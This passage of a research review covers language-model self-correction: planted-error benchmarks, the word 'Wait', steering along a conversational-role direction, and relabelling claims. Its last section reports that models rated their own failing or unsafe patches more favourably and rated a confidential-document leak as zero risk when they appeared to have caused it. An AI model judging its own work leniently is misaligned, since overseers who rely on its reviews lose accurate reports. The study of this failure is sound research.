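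Tsui treats these rates as a lower bound on the share of mistakes that the models had the knowledge to catch. A model might know that a claim is false and still overlook it in a user's message, so the remaining 90% or so could include more mistakes that the models knew enough to catch. The rates are less reliable as a measure of how much moving the text helped, because a model sometimes gets a hard question right on a second attempt, and Tsui's score counts any right answer, whether or not the model noticed its original mistake.

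Models recovered from 88.1% of the errors GPT-4.1 had planted in grade-school problems when those errors appeared in the user's message, but from roughly a tenth or less of their own. The two sets of errors differ in difficulty, and the second includes only mistakes the models had already failed to correct, which would lower the rate under any theory. Even so, relabelling a small model's real mistakes leaves most of them uncorrected. For those mistakes, the simplest explanation is often that the model doesn't know the answer.

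### Correction words in the training data

Tsui found that models used correction markers, such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on", more often when an error was in the user's turn than when the same error was in the model's own turn. The markers were 179.5% more common on GSM8K-SC and 73.6% more common on PRM800K-SC.

He then counted them in public datasets for supervised fine-tuning, the stage of post-training in which a model learns to imitate example responses. In five ordinary instruction datasets, the median response contained none and the 95th-percentile response contained one. In datasets written by reasoning models, the median was 30 for Mixture-of-Thoughts and 170 for OpenThoughts3, where 99% of responses had at least 14.

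Tsui's explanation is that people who write or rate example responses prefer polished ones. A response that makes a mistake and then fixes it looks worse than one that was right from the start, so developers end up with training data in which the assistant almost never corrects itself. The assistant may still learn to correct a user. Reinforcement learning for reasoning, by contrast, doesn't penalise a model for making a mistake on the way to the right result.

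The counts fit this explanation but can't establish it. Reasoning traces are far longer than ordinary responses, so they would contain more of almost any word, and "But" often has nothing to do with correcting a mistake. The datasets are also stand-ins, because the companies behind the 14 models haven't published their own post-training data. One dataset written by a reasoning model, s1K-1.1, had a median count of zero. Tsui notes that this may be why models trained on it still benefit when someone adds "Wait".

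Changing the training data is a better test. Tsui fine-tuned a model on 5,306 examples that contained errors and corrections, using LoRA, a method that trains a small number of added weights. Two passes through the examples reduced the blind spot by 76.0%. So little training is unlikely to have taught the model much mathematics, so the result supports the claim that the model already had the knowledge.

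DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B by fine-tuning a Llama model on responses from its reasoning model R1, with no reinforcement learning of the Llama model itself. The distilled model's blind spot was 2.4% on shuffled objects and 23.3% on logical deduction, compared with 86.4% and 46.6% for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Imitating text full of corrections was apparently enough to remove most of the blind spot for planted errors on the first task and half of it on the second.

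### Training on planted errors does not fix real ones

The blind spot that Tsui reduced by fine-tuning was measured on planted errors. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of training also helps with mistakes a model makes on its own. They taught models to correct planted errors and then gave them real ones.

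Wu and colleagues used three small models, with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and two tasks in which a program can check every step: multiplying four-digit numbers and solving 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles. They trained one copy of each model only on correct working. For the other copy, a fifth of the examples contained one to four planted errors. Each error was followed by the sentence "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. They excluded the wrong steps from what the model learned to predict, so that it would learn to recognise and fix errors without learning to make them.

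To test the models, they cut off a piece of working just after its first error and let the model continue. They planted some of the errors the same way as in training. The others came from the copy trained only on correct working, and should be close to the errors the tested model would make itself.

Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of the planted errors in Sudoku but only 8% of the natural ones. In multiplication, Gemma 3 recognised 83% of the planted errors and 20% of the natural ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 78% of the natural errors in multiplication but corrected only 40% of them, compared with 99% of the planted ones. When it failed to correct a natural error, it repeated the same wrong step a quarter of the time.

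The planted errors were similar in kind to natural mistakes. Wu and colleagues took 100 worked solutions with natural mistakes from each model and had their program generate 10,000 candidate errors at the point of each mistake. At least 95% of the natural mistakes exactly matched one of the candidates. The difference between planted errors and natural mistakes seems to lie in where they occur. The program puts errors at random steps, including ones the model would have had no trouble with. A natural mistake occurs at a step where the model assigns a high probability to the wrong answer, and it may do the same when it rechecks the step. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is why a model may write "Ah! I made a mistake" and then repeat the mistake.

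They had also suspected that checking a multiplication step is about as hard as doing it. They used Sudoku to rule out this explanation, since it is easy to check the row, column and box to see whether a move breaks the rules. The drop from planted to natural errors was just as large in Sudoku.

These models were tiny and the tasks artificial, so the result may not carry over to the larger models that Tsui studied. Still, it shows that a large improvement on planted errors can come with very little improvement on natural ones, which is a reason for caution about Tsui's 76.0%. It also gives a reason why reinforcement learning has worked better than imitation, since reinforcement learning trains a model on its own mistakes, which occur at exactly the steps that are difficult for it.

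The training account can accommodate all this if it becomes more specific. Post-training has to include corrections of the mistakes the model is inclined to make, not just corrections of other mistakes.

### What adding "Wait" does

Tsui reduced the blind spot without training the models, by adding "Wait" after the error in the model's turn and letting the model continue. The average blind spot fell by 89.3%, and accuracy averaged over the three datasets rose from 29% to 75%. "But" and "However" also helped, though less on the longer problems. On SCLI5, models did slightly better after "Wait" than when the error came from the user.

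Adding a word can't give a model new knowledge of arithmetic, so this is good evidence that the knowledge was available. It is weaker evidence about what the model would do unaided, because "Wait" suggests that something is wrong. Every item in this benchmark contains an error, so the 89.3% figure doesn't measure how often the same word would lead a model to abandon a correct answer. GPT-3.5 often abandoned correct answers when Huang and colleagues asked it to review its responses to common-sense questions.

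Essential AI (2025) found in *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* that the word "Wait" has a similar effect before any post-training. The company tested 40 snapshots of the OLMo-2 models, saved at different stages of pre-training, on maths, code, logic and trivia questions. Each question came with faulty working followed by "Wait,". For example, one snapshot continued, "we forgot the cow! So the answer is 8."

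Some of the faulty working came from stronger models that had altered a correct solution, and some from the OLMo-2 models' own failed attempts. Across 240 combinations of six datasets and 40 snapshots, the models recovered from at least one error in 231 when the working came from another source, and in 154 when it was their own. Counting a single recovery is a lenient measure, and the two counts aren't directly comparable, because the models' own failed attempts came only from questions that every snapshot of that size had got wrong. But the results show that some ability to correct errors develops during pre-training. With the altered solutions, accuracy also rose with more pre-training.

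Essential AI also looked at how "Wait," works, by comparing it with no added text and with "Wait, I made a mistake". Its effect turned out to be a mixture of the two:

accuracy after "Wait," = e × (accuracy after "Wait, I made a mistake") + (1 − e) × (accuracy with no added text)

Here e is the share of responses that explicitly mention an error after "Wait,", and the last term counts only correct answers that don't mention one. Suppose a model gets 60% right after "Wait, I made a mistake" and 20% right with no added text. If half of its responses after "Wait," mention an error, it should get 40% right with that prompt. "Wait," therefore helps when it leads to a response that mentions an error, and otherwise makes little difference.

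This result also qualifies Tsui's account. If models rarely correct errors unprompted even before post-training, then the problem already existed and post-training didn't remove it.

### Models trained to reason

Reasoning models had small blind spots on Tsui's benchmark, and some did better with errors in their own turn than with errors in the user's turn. The table shows average accuracy over the three datasets when the error is in the model's turn. The last column is for a reasoning model built on the same base, or for the same model with thinking turned on.

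| Model | Without reasoning | With "Wait" added | Reasoning version |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 / R1 | 57.8% | 91.8% | 90.8% |
| phi-4 / phi-4-reasoning-plus | 32.5% | 70.4% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 12.1% | 88.4% | 84.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 4.6% | 79.1% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 10.2% | 86.9% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 33.5% | 86.5% | 87.6% |

For most of these models, adding one word improved self-correction about as much as training to reason did. Tsui suggests that reinforcement learning teaches a model to produce such words on its own. When QwQ-32B corrected an error in GSM8K-SC, its first word was "Wait" 72.5% of the time. The first words of other reasoning models were less predictable, and Qwen3-32B most often began with "The".

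The Qwen3 models are hard to explain if models fail to correct themselves simply because they saw too few corrections in training. Each model uses the same weights with thinking on or off, so even one that corrected almost nothing with thinking off had been trained on a great deal of text containing corrections. It must have learned to correct itself in one mode but not the other. Whether a model corrects itself therefore depends on whether its training examples of correction came in a setting similar to its current one.

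Other research examines what reasoning training changes inside a model. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, its activations, which each layer updates. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to some behaviour and push the activations along it, a technique called steering. Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found a direction in the base model Llama-3.1-8B that made a reasoning model derived from it go back and reconsider its working. Steering the base model along the same direction did not have this effect. Part of what the reasoning model uses was therefore already present in the base model, but was not yet connected to the behaviour. This fits Tsui's general picture, though it suggests that "latent ability" can mean something less than a complete skill that only needs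 a prompt.

### The conversational-role direction

Tsui used steering to find out what differs inside a model when the same error appears in the two turns. He worked with Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, starting with GSM8K-SC.

For each problem, he ran the model on both versions of the prompt and recorded its activations at the last token of the error. He subtracted the activations for the user's turn from those for the model's turn and averaged the differences over all N problems:

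d = (1/N) Σ (h_model − h_user)

The error is the same in both versions, so its content should largely cancel out, leaving the effect of whose turn it appears in. Tsui calls d the conversational-role direction. He calculated it separately for each dataset, and from the middle layers onward the resulting directions were much more similar than in 1,000 random reshufflings of the data. The direction therefore doesn't depend on the particular problem.

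He then put the error in the model's turn and changed the activations at one token, the last one of the error, and in one layer:

h_new = h + αd

Because d points from the user's turn towards the model's, a negative α pushes the activations towards what they would have been if the user had made the error. The model then continued as usual. As controls, Tsui pushed the activations the opposite way and, by the same amount, in a random direction.

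The table shows accuracy in per cent. The steered columns use the direction from GSM8K-SC for all three datasets.

| Model and dataset | No steering | α = −3 | α = −5 | Random, α = −3 | Error in user's turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K-SC | 1.9 | 25.8 | 31.4 | 1.9 | 65.2 |
| Llama, SCLI5 | 13.6 | 48.6 | 27.3 | 0.0 | 79.7 |
| Llama, PRM800K-SC | 2.0 | 13.4 | 12.3 | 2.2 | 18.1 |
| Qwen, GSM8K-SC | 19.0 | 31.4 | 60.8 | 19.1 | 89.5 |
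| Qwen, SCLI5 | 55.9 | 63.3 | 66.4 | 59.8 | 68.2 |
| Qwen, PRM800K-SC | 14.1 | 20.5 | 26.6 | 14.5 | 57.6 |

On GSM8K-SC, steering clearly made both models correct more errors, while the random direction had no effect at α = −3. Steering Llama in the opposite direction reduced its accuracy to zero. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, since Tsui changed the activations but not the text.

Some other results are less clear. On SCLI5, a random push of the same size lowered Llama's score from 13.6% to zero, so the model was fragile on this test and the comparison with the random control overstates the real direction's effect. Qwen had little room to improve on SCLI5, and pushing it the wrong way helped about as much as pushing it the right way. On GSM8K-SC, pushing Qwen the wrong way at α = −5 also raised accuracy, to 27.6%, which suggests that a large enough push can have an effect regardless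 of its direction.

Steering also never recovered all the accuracy the models had when errors were presented as the user's. On GSM8K-SC, the best setting closed a little under half of Llama's gap and about 60% of Qwen's. Either something else accounts for the rest, or a change at one token in one layer is too crude to capture it. Since the role label and the turn's position changed together when Tsui calculated d, the direction may represent either or both. He tested only two small models, so it is unclear whether larger ones have a similar direction.

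Steering and "Wait" seem to work differently. Tsui reports that "Wait" operates through a pathway nearly independent of the role direction. Steering changes how the model represents the text it has already read, while "Wait" leaves that representation unchanged and adds a word that usually comes before second thoughts. This would explain why "Wait" also works on Essential AI's snapshots, which hadn't yet learned to act as an assistant.

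"Wait" also has a larger effect than steering. On PRM800K-SC, it raised Qwen2.5-7B to 44.2%, compared with 26.6% for the best steering result. It raised Llama-3.3-70B to 46.0%, compared with 35.9% when the user made the error. This suggests that "Wait" does more than make a model treat its own text like a user's.

A model's confidence may affect whether it produces a word such as "Wait" unprompted. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that when reasoning models reached an answer partway through their working, they wrote "Wait", "But", "Hmm" or a similar word next at least half the time. Steering the models along a direction associated with confidence changed the probability of these words. A model that is sure of a wrong answer might therefore fail to question it even if its training contained many corrections, which would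 help explain why Wu and colleagues' models missed so many natural errors.

If Tsui's view is right, a model should correct an error in a peer's text about as readily as a user's error, even if the peer is a copy of the model. This prediction assumes that the text appears outside the model's own turn, in a setting where training taught the model to make corrections.

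## The view that the role label decides which errors get named

Tsui's test changes both the role label and the turn's position. Chen and colleagues tried to change only the label. They left the error in the model's own working, added an exact copy of it under a different label, and asked the model to check its work. Models named and rejected the error far more often when the copy was present, and Chen and colleagues concluded that the failure to self-correct comes largely from the chat template.

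Their results are good evidence that a model names an error more readily when the conversation presents the error separately from the model's own working. It is less clear how much of this effect comes from the role label itself. The models' final answers also hardly improved.

### One claim under several labels

The models worked as agents that write their reasoning in marked "thought" blocks within the assistant's turn. For each problem, Chen and colleagues took an agent's clean working, inserted a new thought with a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, and let the agent continue for two turns. They kept the problem only if the agent didn't correct the claim. The resulting "failure pool" contains only errors that the models didn't point out unprompted, so the results don't measure how common such errors are.

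They then continued each conversation in five ways:

- In the baseline, the claim appears only in the agent's own thought.
- A user message repeats the claim and contains nothing else.
- A user message repeats the claim after the word "Wait".
- A tool response repeats the claim, as if a calculator had returned it.
- A system message repeats the claim between tags that read "memory", as if it came from the agent's stored notes.

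In all five, the agent then gets the same request to audit its reasoning, explicitly identify any intermediate result that looks wrong, and correct it before answering. A program checks that every copy matches the original claim exactly. The request always opens a new turn, so the agent has to write something, whereas some of Tsui's models failed simply by ending their turn.

A run counts as a success only if the agent says that the planted claim is wrong, regardless of its final answer. Qwen2.5-72B judged all the responses, and a second judge, Llama-3.3-70B, agreed with it on 92.5% of a sample of 200. In 14 of the 15 disagreements, Qwen marked a success where Llama did not. Agreement was lowest, at 82.5%, on responses that Qwen had written.

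### Results in twelve settings

Chen and colleagues tested nine models on three kinds of problem: grade-school maths, generated puzzles about the order of five items, and similar puzzles in multiple-choice form. The study covered 12 combinations of model and problem type, with 30 problems in each. The table gives the share of baseline runs in which the agent named the error, and the gain in percentage points when a copy appeared under each label. Gains in parentheses were not statistically significant.

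| Model and problems | Baseline | User | User, "Wait" | Tool | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 16.7% | +26.7 | +23.3 | +26.7 | +53.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths | 0.0% | +60.0 | +56.7 | (+3.3) | +86.7 |
| GPT-4o, maths | 40.0% | +50.0 | (+20.0) | +46.7 | +43.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53.3% | +40.0 | +40.0 | +36.7 | +40.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, maths | 66.7% | (+6.7) | (+6.7) | (0.0) | +23.3 |
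| Gemma-3-12B, maths | 30.0% | +66.7 | +63.3 | no tool label | +66.7 |
| Phi-4-14B, maths | 20.0% | +73.3 | +66.7 | +73.3 | +80.0 |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 76.7% | (+16.7) | (+6.7) | (+3.3) | (+16.7) |
| Qwen3-30B, maths | 53.3% | (−3.3) | (+3.3) | (0.0) | +30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, generated puzzles | 0.0% | +80.0 | +70.0 | +56.7 | +63.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, generated puzzles | 0.0% | +93.3 | +60.0 | +26.7 | +76.7 |
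| Qwen2.5-72B, multiple choice | 66.7% | (+6.7) | (+10.0) | (+16.7) | (+13.3) |

At least one label produced a significant gain in 10 of the 12 settings, and these gains ranged from 23 to 93 points. With 48 comparisons, two or three would look significant by chance even if the labels did nothing. After a standard correction for this, nine settings still showed a significant gain, but Gemini no longer did. The other two settings without a significant gain, gpt-oss-20B and the multiple-choice puzzles, had high baselines and so less room to improve.

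The generated puzzles are a useful test because checking a wrong claim about the order of two items takes several steps. The large gains on these puzzles suggest that a copy of the claim does more than prompt a quick recalculation.

Results differed widely between the external labels. On maths, Llama named the error in 86.7% of runs when the copy appeared as a memory but in only 3.3% when it appeared as a calculator's result. Chen and colleagues suggest that models reject a claim most readily when it appears in the kind of message where such claims normally belong. If so, Llama should have named wrong sums most often when they appeared as a calculator's result, but it named them least often there. This matters for agents because they often receive other models' text as tool output.

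Some of the variation comes from the templates. Gemma-3's template has no tool label, so it drops the tool message, and it turns system messages into user messages. Gemma-3's memory result is therefore a second result for the user label.

The sample is also small, with only 30 problems, so each one is worth 3.3 points. When Chen and colleagues reran Qwen2.5-72B on the maths problems for another experiment, at a temperature of zero, the baseline was 30.0% instead of 16.7% and the memory condition was 80.0% instead of 70.0%. The gain was about the same in both runs, but because the scores shifted this much, small differences between labels don't mean much. On 15 of the problems at a temperature of 0.5, the gain from the memory label fell to 29 points.

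### From 16.7% to 70.0%

Qwen2.5-72B named the error in 5 of the 30 maths problems in the baseline and in 21 with the memory copy. That copy sets the claim apart from the surrounding text, puts it under the system label and also describes it as a memory. Chen and colleagues tried to separate these effects with a series of wrappers:

| How the claim appears | Error named |
|---|---|
| Only in the agent's thought | 16.7% |
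| Repeated in square brackets | 33.3% |
| Repeated after "NOTE:" | 36.7% |
| Repeated between tags that read "x", with no role label | 40.0% |
| System message, nonsense tag ("xqzy") | 30.0% |
| System message, "note" tag | 50.0% |
| System message, "context" or "reference" tag | 53.3% |
| System message, "retrieved" tag | 63.3% |
| System message, "memory" tag | 70.0% |

They attribute 23.3 points of the gain to the boundary around the claim and the other 30 to the role label. This is hard to accept because, when they replaced "memory" with the nonsense tag "xqzy", the system label did no better than the wrappers that had no role label. The additional gain appeared only when the tag named the kind of text the model was reading.

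The user and tool labels each brought Qwen to 43.3%, just one problem more than the best wrapper without a role label. This also suggests that, for this model and these problems, describing where the claim came from mattered more than the role marker in the chat template. The results are still compatible with a broader version of the view, in which a model names errors more readily when it takes the text to come from an outside source. Chen and colleagues tested these wrappers only on Qwen and only on maths. The role label may have contributed more to Llama's jump from zero to 60.0% with a plain user message, but the same controls would be needed to tell.

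### Addressability

Chen and colleagues explain their results by addressability, a model's ability to treat a claim as a separate object that it can name and reject. They suggest that instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, gives it a lot of practice at responding to claims from users, tools and system messages, but little at picking out a line of its own reasoning and objecting to it. When someone asks for an audit, the model does what it has practised and works the problem out again. When the claim is copied under another label, such as memory, it becomes the kind of claim the model has learned to answer, so the model writes that the memory is incorrect and explains why.

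Chen and colleagues, like Tsui, attribute the problem to post-training. Tsui thinks it included too few examples of corrections, while Chen and colleagues think it didn't teach models to refer to parts of their own reasoning, and that more examples of corrected answers might not fix this. They propose marking individual claims in the model's reasoning during training but haven't tried it.

Repeating a claim draws attention to it under any label, so repetition alone might explain the gains. To check this, Chen and colleagues put the second copy in another of the agent's own thoughts, at the same point in the conversation as the memory message. Qwen named the error in 23.3% of runs, a rise of 6.7 points that could easily be due to chance. Repetition and position therefore explain little of the rise to 70.0%. This control is the paper's best evidence that it matters whether a claim appears as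 the agent's own, and it addresses a problem in Tsui's design, where label and position changed together. It doesn't separate the effect of the system label from that of the word "memory", because the memory message differs from the copy in the thought in both respects.

A model might also need only a reason to be suspicious. Chen and colleagues replaced the audit request with three other prompts and added no copy of the claim. Qwen named the error in 3.3% of runs after a warning that its previous thoughts might contain errors, and in none after a warning that its intermediate arithmetic might be wrong. It named the error in 23.3% of runs when asked to restate the intermediate results and then verify them. With all three prompts, it usually recomputed the answer correctly without singling out the wrong line. But the audit request had asked the model to identify wrong results explicitly, and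 removing it may partly explain why two of the prompts did worse than the baseline.

The gain from the memory label also depended heavily on the wording of the audit request. Across five versions, the gain ranged from 6.7 to 53.3 points, and the main experiments used the version with the largest gain. The smallest gain came from a version that asked the agent to point out any wrong value "by name". That version doubled the baseline to 33.3%, while the memory copy reached only 40.0%. Perhaps models can address their own thoughts better than the main results suggest, if the request is specific enough.

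In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs*, Yee, Li and colleagues (2024) altered numbers in correct working that GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3-70B had written, let the models continue, and reviewed the results by hand. All three models openly corrected more of the errors when the working began with a reminder about "being careful to notice and fix any mistakes". GPT-4 did so most often when the altered number contradicted one earlier in the text, and least often when the error appeared twice. The role label was the same throughout, so models can identify a mistake in their own text, at least when they have good evidence against it.

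Splitting the working into steps also helps models locate their own mistakes. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight models solve problems one step at a time, then asked each model to find the first mistake in the working for each of its wrong answers. The model saw the working either as numbered steps and gave a step number, or as continuous text and quoted the faulty passage. Depending on the model, it pointed to the first mistake or somewhere before it in 36% to 90% of cases with numbered steps, and in 17% to 67% with continuous text.

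Three Claude models chose the reference answers by vote, and giving a number may be easier than quoting the right passage. Even so, the result fits the idea that a model needs something discrete to refer to, and it suggests that this object doesn't have to come from another speaker.

Chen and colleagues relabelled only false claims, so a model that objected to anything repeated just before an audit request would have scored perfectly. They acknowledge that they did not test how often relabelling leads a model to reject a correct step. They also knew which claim to copy, whereas in practice someone would first have to find the suspect step, which models have struggled to do since the experiments of Tyen and colleagues.

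### Right answers that leave the error standing

The strict score does not count much of what the agents got right. Chen and colleagues rescored the maths runs of their two largest open models on the final answer alone. All figures are percentages of 30 problems.

| Copy of the claim | Qwen, error named | Qwen, right answer | Llama, error named | Llama, right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 16.7 | 76.7 | 0.0 | 70.0 |
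| User | 43.3 | 86.7 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| User, "Wait" | 40.0 | 80.0 | 56.7 | 73.3 |
| Tool | 43.3 | 76.7 | 3.3 | 86.7 |
| Memory | 70.0 | 80.0 | 86.7 | 56.7 |

None of the changes in final answers was statistically significant. In the baseline, Llama solved 21 of the 30 problems by silent re-derivation, without naming the planted error. The failure pool therefore consists mostly of errors the agents didn't mention, rather than problems they couldn't solve. Relabelling leads the agents to name those errors, but there is no good evidence that it makes their answers more accurate.

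Naming the error may even do some harm. With the memory copy, Llama named the error in 26 runs but solved only 17 problems, so in at least nine runs it rejected the false claim and still got the answer wrong. Chen and colleagues suggest that when an agent explicitly replaces one value, it sometimes commits to another wrong one.

Tsui did find a large change in final answers when he moved errors to the user's message. The audit request probably explains much of the difference between his result and this experiment's. Tsui didn't ask his models to check anything, whereas every agent in this experiment received an audit request, which may be enough to make a model redo the sum.

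The strict score also affects how relabelling compares with other methods. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer, and in Chain-of-Verification it writes checking questions and answers them separately. On Qwen's maths problems, Self-Refine led to explicit correction in 6.7% of runs and Chain-of-Verification in 10.0%, against 30.0% for the baseline in that batch and 80.0% for the memory copy. But Chen and colleagues report that both methods reached correct answers without naming the wrong step, so these figures are of little use for deciding which method a user should prefer.

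Making an error larger can also have opposite effects on explicit and silent correction. Yee and colleagues compared small errors, made by raising a number by 1, with large ones, made by raising it by 101. GPT-4 openly corrected more of the large errors and silently recovered from fewer, while Claude 3 Opus did the reverse. The researchers infer that different mechanisms produce the two kinds of recovery, but because the models differed, it is hard to say what either mechanism responds to.

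Silent correction also occurs in reasoning models. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) planted arithmetic errors in the thinking these models do before they answer. In one example, a model carried 3 + 4 = 6 through its thinking to a conclusion of $20, then gave the correct answer, $18. Three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave the correct answer after a wrong conclusion on 55% to 78% of the grade-school problems, and corrected the error within their thinking on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected the error within its thinking much more often, on 42.7% of the same problems and 81.9% of a harder set. The scoring checked only whether the thinking ended at the right result, so some of these corrections may not have named the error either.

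Phan and colleagues argue that the models detect the error rather than solve the problem again, because the pattern persisted when the researchers hid the question and left only the corrupted working. They also found a direction in the models' activations that distinguishes these recoveries from ordinary correct answers. In two models, the words most closely associated with this direction included "Wait" and "Nope". Steering Qwen3-4B along it raised accuracy on problems with planted errors from 77% to nearly 90%, and steering the opposite way lowered accuracy to just above 50%. So a model may have an internal signal that a step is wrong even when it doesn't mention the error.

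Models rarely recovered silently from errors that nobody had planted. When a model's thinking went wrong on its own, the final answer was right in at most about 11% of cases, across four models and two sets of problems. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports finding no silent corrections in unaltered reasoning, except where the model had probably seen the problem in training. Wu and colleagues also found that models caught fewer natural errors than planted ones, so planting errors may partly explain the high rates of silent re-derivation.

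### Models that already name their errors

Relabelling helps least when a model already names its errors on request. DeepSeek-R1 named the planted error in all 57 of its runs, including those where the error appeared only in its own thought. However, rate limits left only 10 to 13 runs per condition. The reasoning model gpt-oss-20B named the error in 76.7% of baseline runs, and no label improved that rate significantly.

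Training to reason doesn't guarantee a high baseline, however, and may not be necessary for one. Even with reasoning turned on, Qwen3-30B named 53.3% of errors at baseline and gained 30 points from the memory label. GPT-4.1, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, named 82.4% of errors in the baseline of a smaller experiment. Chen and colleagues therefore limit their explanation to models with room to improve, mainly standard instruction-tuned ones.

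R1 got a perfect score and the models distilled from it almost never named errors, but the two were tested differently. Chen and colleagues asked R1 for an audit in a new message, while Phan and colleagues had the distilled models continue their reasoning without asking them to look for mistakes. The distilled models are also much smaller.

### Adopting a false claim

Chen and colleagues also tested whether a label that helps a model reject a false claim could make it more likely to accept one. They took problems that the agents had solved correctly, inserted a false claim, and checked whether it became the final answer. Qwen2.5-72B adopted the claim on about 83% of maths problems when it appeared in the agent's own thought. When the claim came from a user message, a tool response or a memory, Qwen and Llama each adopted it on at most 3.3% of problems in either maths or logic. That is about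 as often as they gave the same wrong answer with nothing inserted.

Models show this resistance only when no one in the prompt endorses the claim. That may be why users misled models so much more often in Nam and colleagues' experiments, where the users said they believed the wrong answer.

The 83% is hard to reconcile with the final-answer scores, in which the same model solved 76.7% of maths problems despite a planted error in its own thought. The two figures don't directly contradict each other, because the problems and prompts differed. But the 83% comes from one model on one kind of problem, so it isn't an estimate of how often models in general adopt errors in their own reasoning.

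### The disagreement about "Wait"

Chen and colleagues think that the role label accounts for most of the gain and that the word "Wait", which Tsui used to trigger self-correction, is incidental. Their evidence is that adding "Wait" before the claim in a user message left the gain unchanged or made it smaller in 10 of the 12 settings. On generated puzzles, adding it lowered Llama's result by 33 points.

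But Tsui added "Wait" to the model's own turn, where no label changed, whereas Chen and colleagues put it in a user's message, where the label had already changed. Their comparison shows that a user's message works without "Wait", but not that the word is unimportant in the model's own turn. Tsui's results there are strong evidence against the claim that a model needs a different label before it can correct itself. To settle the matter, someone would have to add "Wait" inside the agent's own thought and count how often the agent then names the error, which Tsui's final-answer score doesn't measure.

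Tsui also has the stronger internal evidence that the role matters, because steering along his conversational-role direction changed what models did. Chen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict whether Qwen would name the error, using the model's final-layer representation of the copied claim and the audit request. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time, the same as always guessing the more common outcome. This was a crude test, and the relevant change may lie in earlier layers.

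The role-label view predicts that when text is labeled as a peer's, a model will name an error in it equally often whether the text came from another copy of the model or from any other source.

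## The view that models judge their own work leniently

A model has no reason to correct a mistake that it judges to be good work. Khullar and colleagues tested this judgement by asking models to rate code, essays and actions. Models often rated the same work more favourably when the conversation implied that they had produced it.

The experiments are good evidence that a model's rating of a piece of work can depend on where the work appears. They also suggest that the distortion is greatest when the model actually produced the work, which neither the consistency view nor the role-label view predicts. This second finding is much clearer for code than for the other tasks.

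### Who produced the work, and who appears to have

When a coding agent reviews its own patch (a proposed change to a program), the model wrote the patch, and the patch also appears in the model's own turn. Khullar and colleagues varied these two factors separately by having a model rate either its own work or someone else's, shown either in the model's turn or in a user's message.

Their baseline is a fresh context, where the work is in a user's message, usually without a named author. They compared it with a previous-turn format, where the work is in an earlier assistant turn, and a same-turn format, where the model produces the work and rates it in a single reply.

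The bias for each item is a difference between two ratings:

Δ = rating when the format implies authorship − rating in a fresh context

A positive Δ for correctness, or a negative Δ for risk, means the model was more lenient when it appeared to be the author. The work is identical in both ratings, so a model's preference for its own style can't produce a difference unless the format triggers that preference.

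The ten models came from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and included Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Newer models have since replaced all three. They worked with several kinds of material:

- Patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems with tests that show whether a patch works. The researchers picked problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common.
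- Patches containing a security flaw, which models rated for risk and either approved or didn't.
- 200 written computer-use scenarios. Half involved phishing or scam emails, and the rest ranged from fake technical support to genuine system notifications.
- A simulated office in which an assistant handling email could leak confidential documents.
- Simpler tests with ethical dilemmas and multiple-choice questions.

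### Bad patches became harder to pick out

The ratings can be checked against SWE-bench's tests, which show whether each patch works. Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

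When GPT-5 rated its own patches, its AUROC was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. It therefore put about 1 in 100 pairs of patches in the wrong order in a fresh context, and about 11 in 100 when it wrote and rated the patch in one reply.

GPT-5's ratings rose most for patches that failed the tests. Working patches may have had less room to rise on a ten-point scale, which could account for some of the difference, but a developer who relies on the ratings would still let more bad code through. If GPT-5 had instead added a point to every rating, a developer could have corrected for it by requiring a higher score. Its AUROC would not have changed either, because AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings.

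Models also became more lenient when rating risk and deciding what to approve. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve an unsafe patch when the format implied that the model had written it. In the simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when it appeared to have leaked them itself. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer.

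The computer-use ratings aren't quite comparable across formats, because in a fresh context the model judges an action that someone might take, while in the other formats it judges one that has already happened. That difference might lower a rating somewhat, but it hardly justifies a 0 for leaking confidential documents. Khullar and colleagues also left out cases where a model denied having taken a harmful action or substituted a safer one. The models were probably least lenient in those cases, so excluding them may make the bias look larger than it is.

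### Models rating each other's work

If the previous-turn format by itself raised ratings, it would do so regardless of which model wrote the patch. To check this, Khullar and colleagues had models rate each other's work and put the results in a grid, with a row for each rater and a column for each writer. Each cell shows the average change in rating when the work was moved from a user's message into the rater's own turn.

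Ratings changed most when models rated their own work. When they rated another model's work, the bias was often weak or absent, though some pairs of models still showed it. The same pattern appeared in ratings of code correctness, code risk and the harmfulness of short stories written in response to ethical dilemmas.

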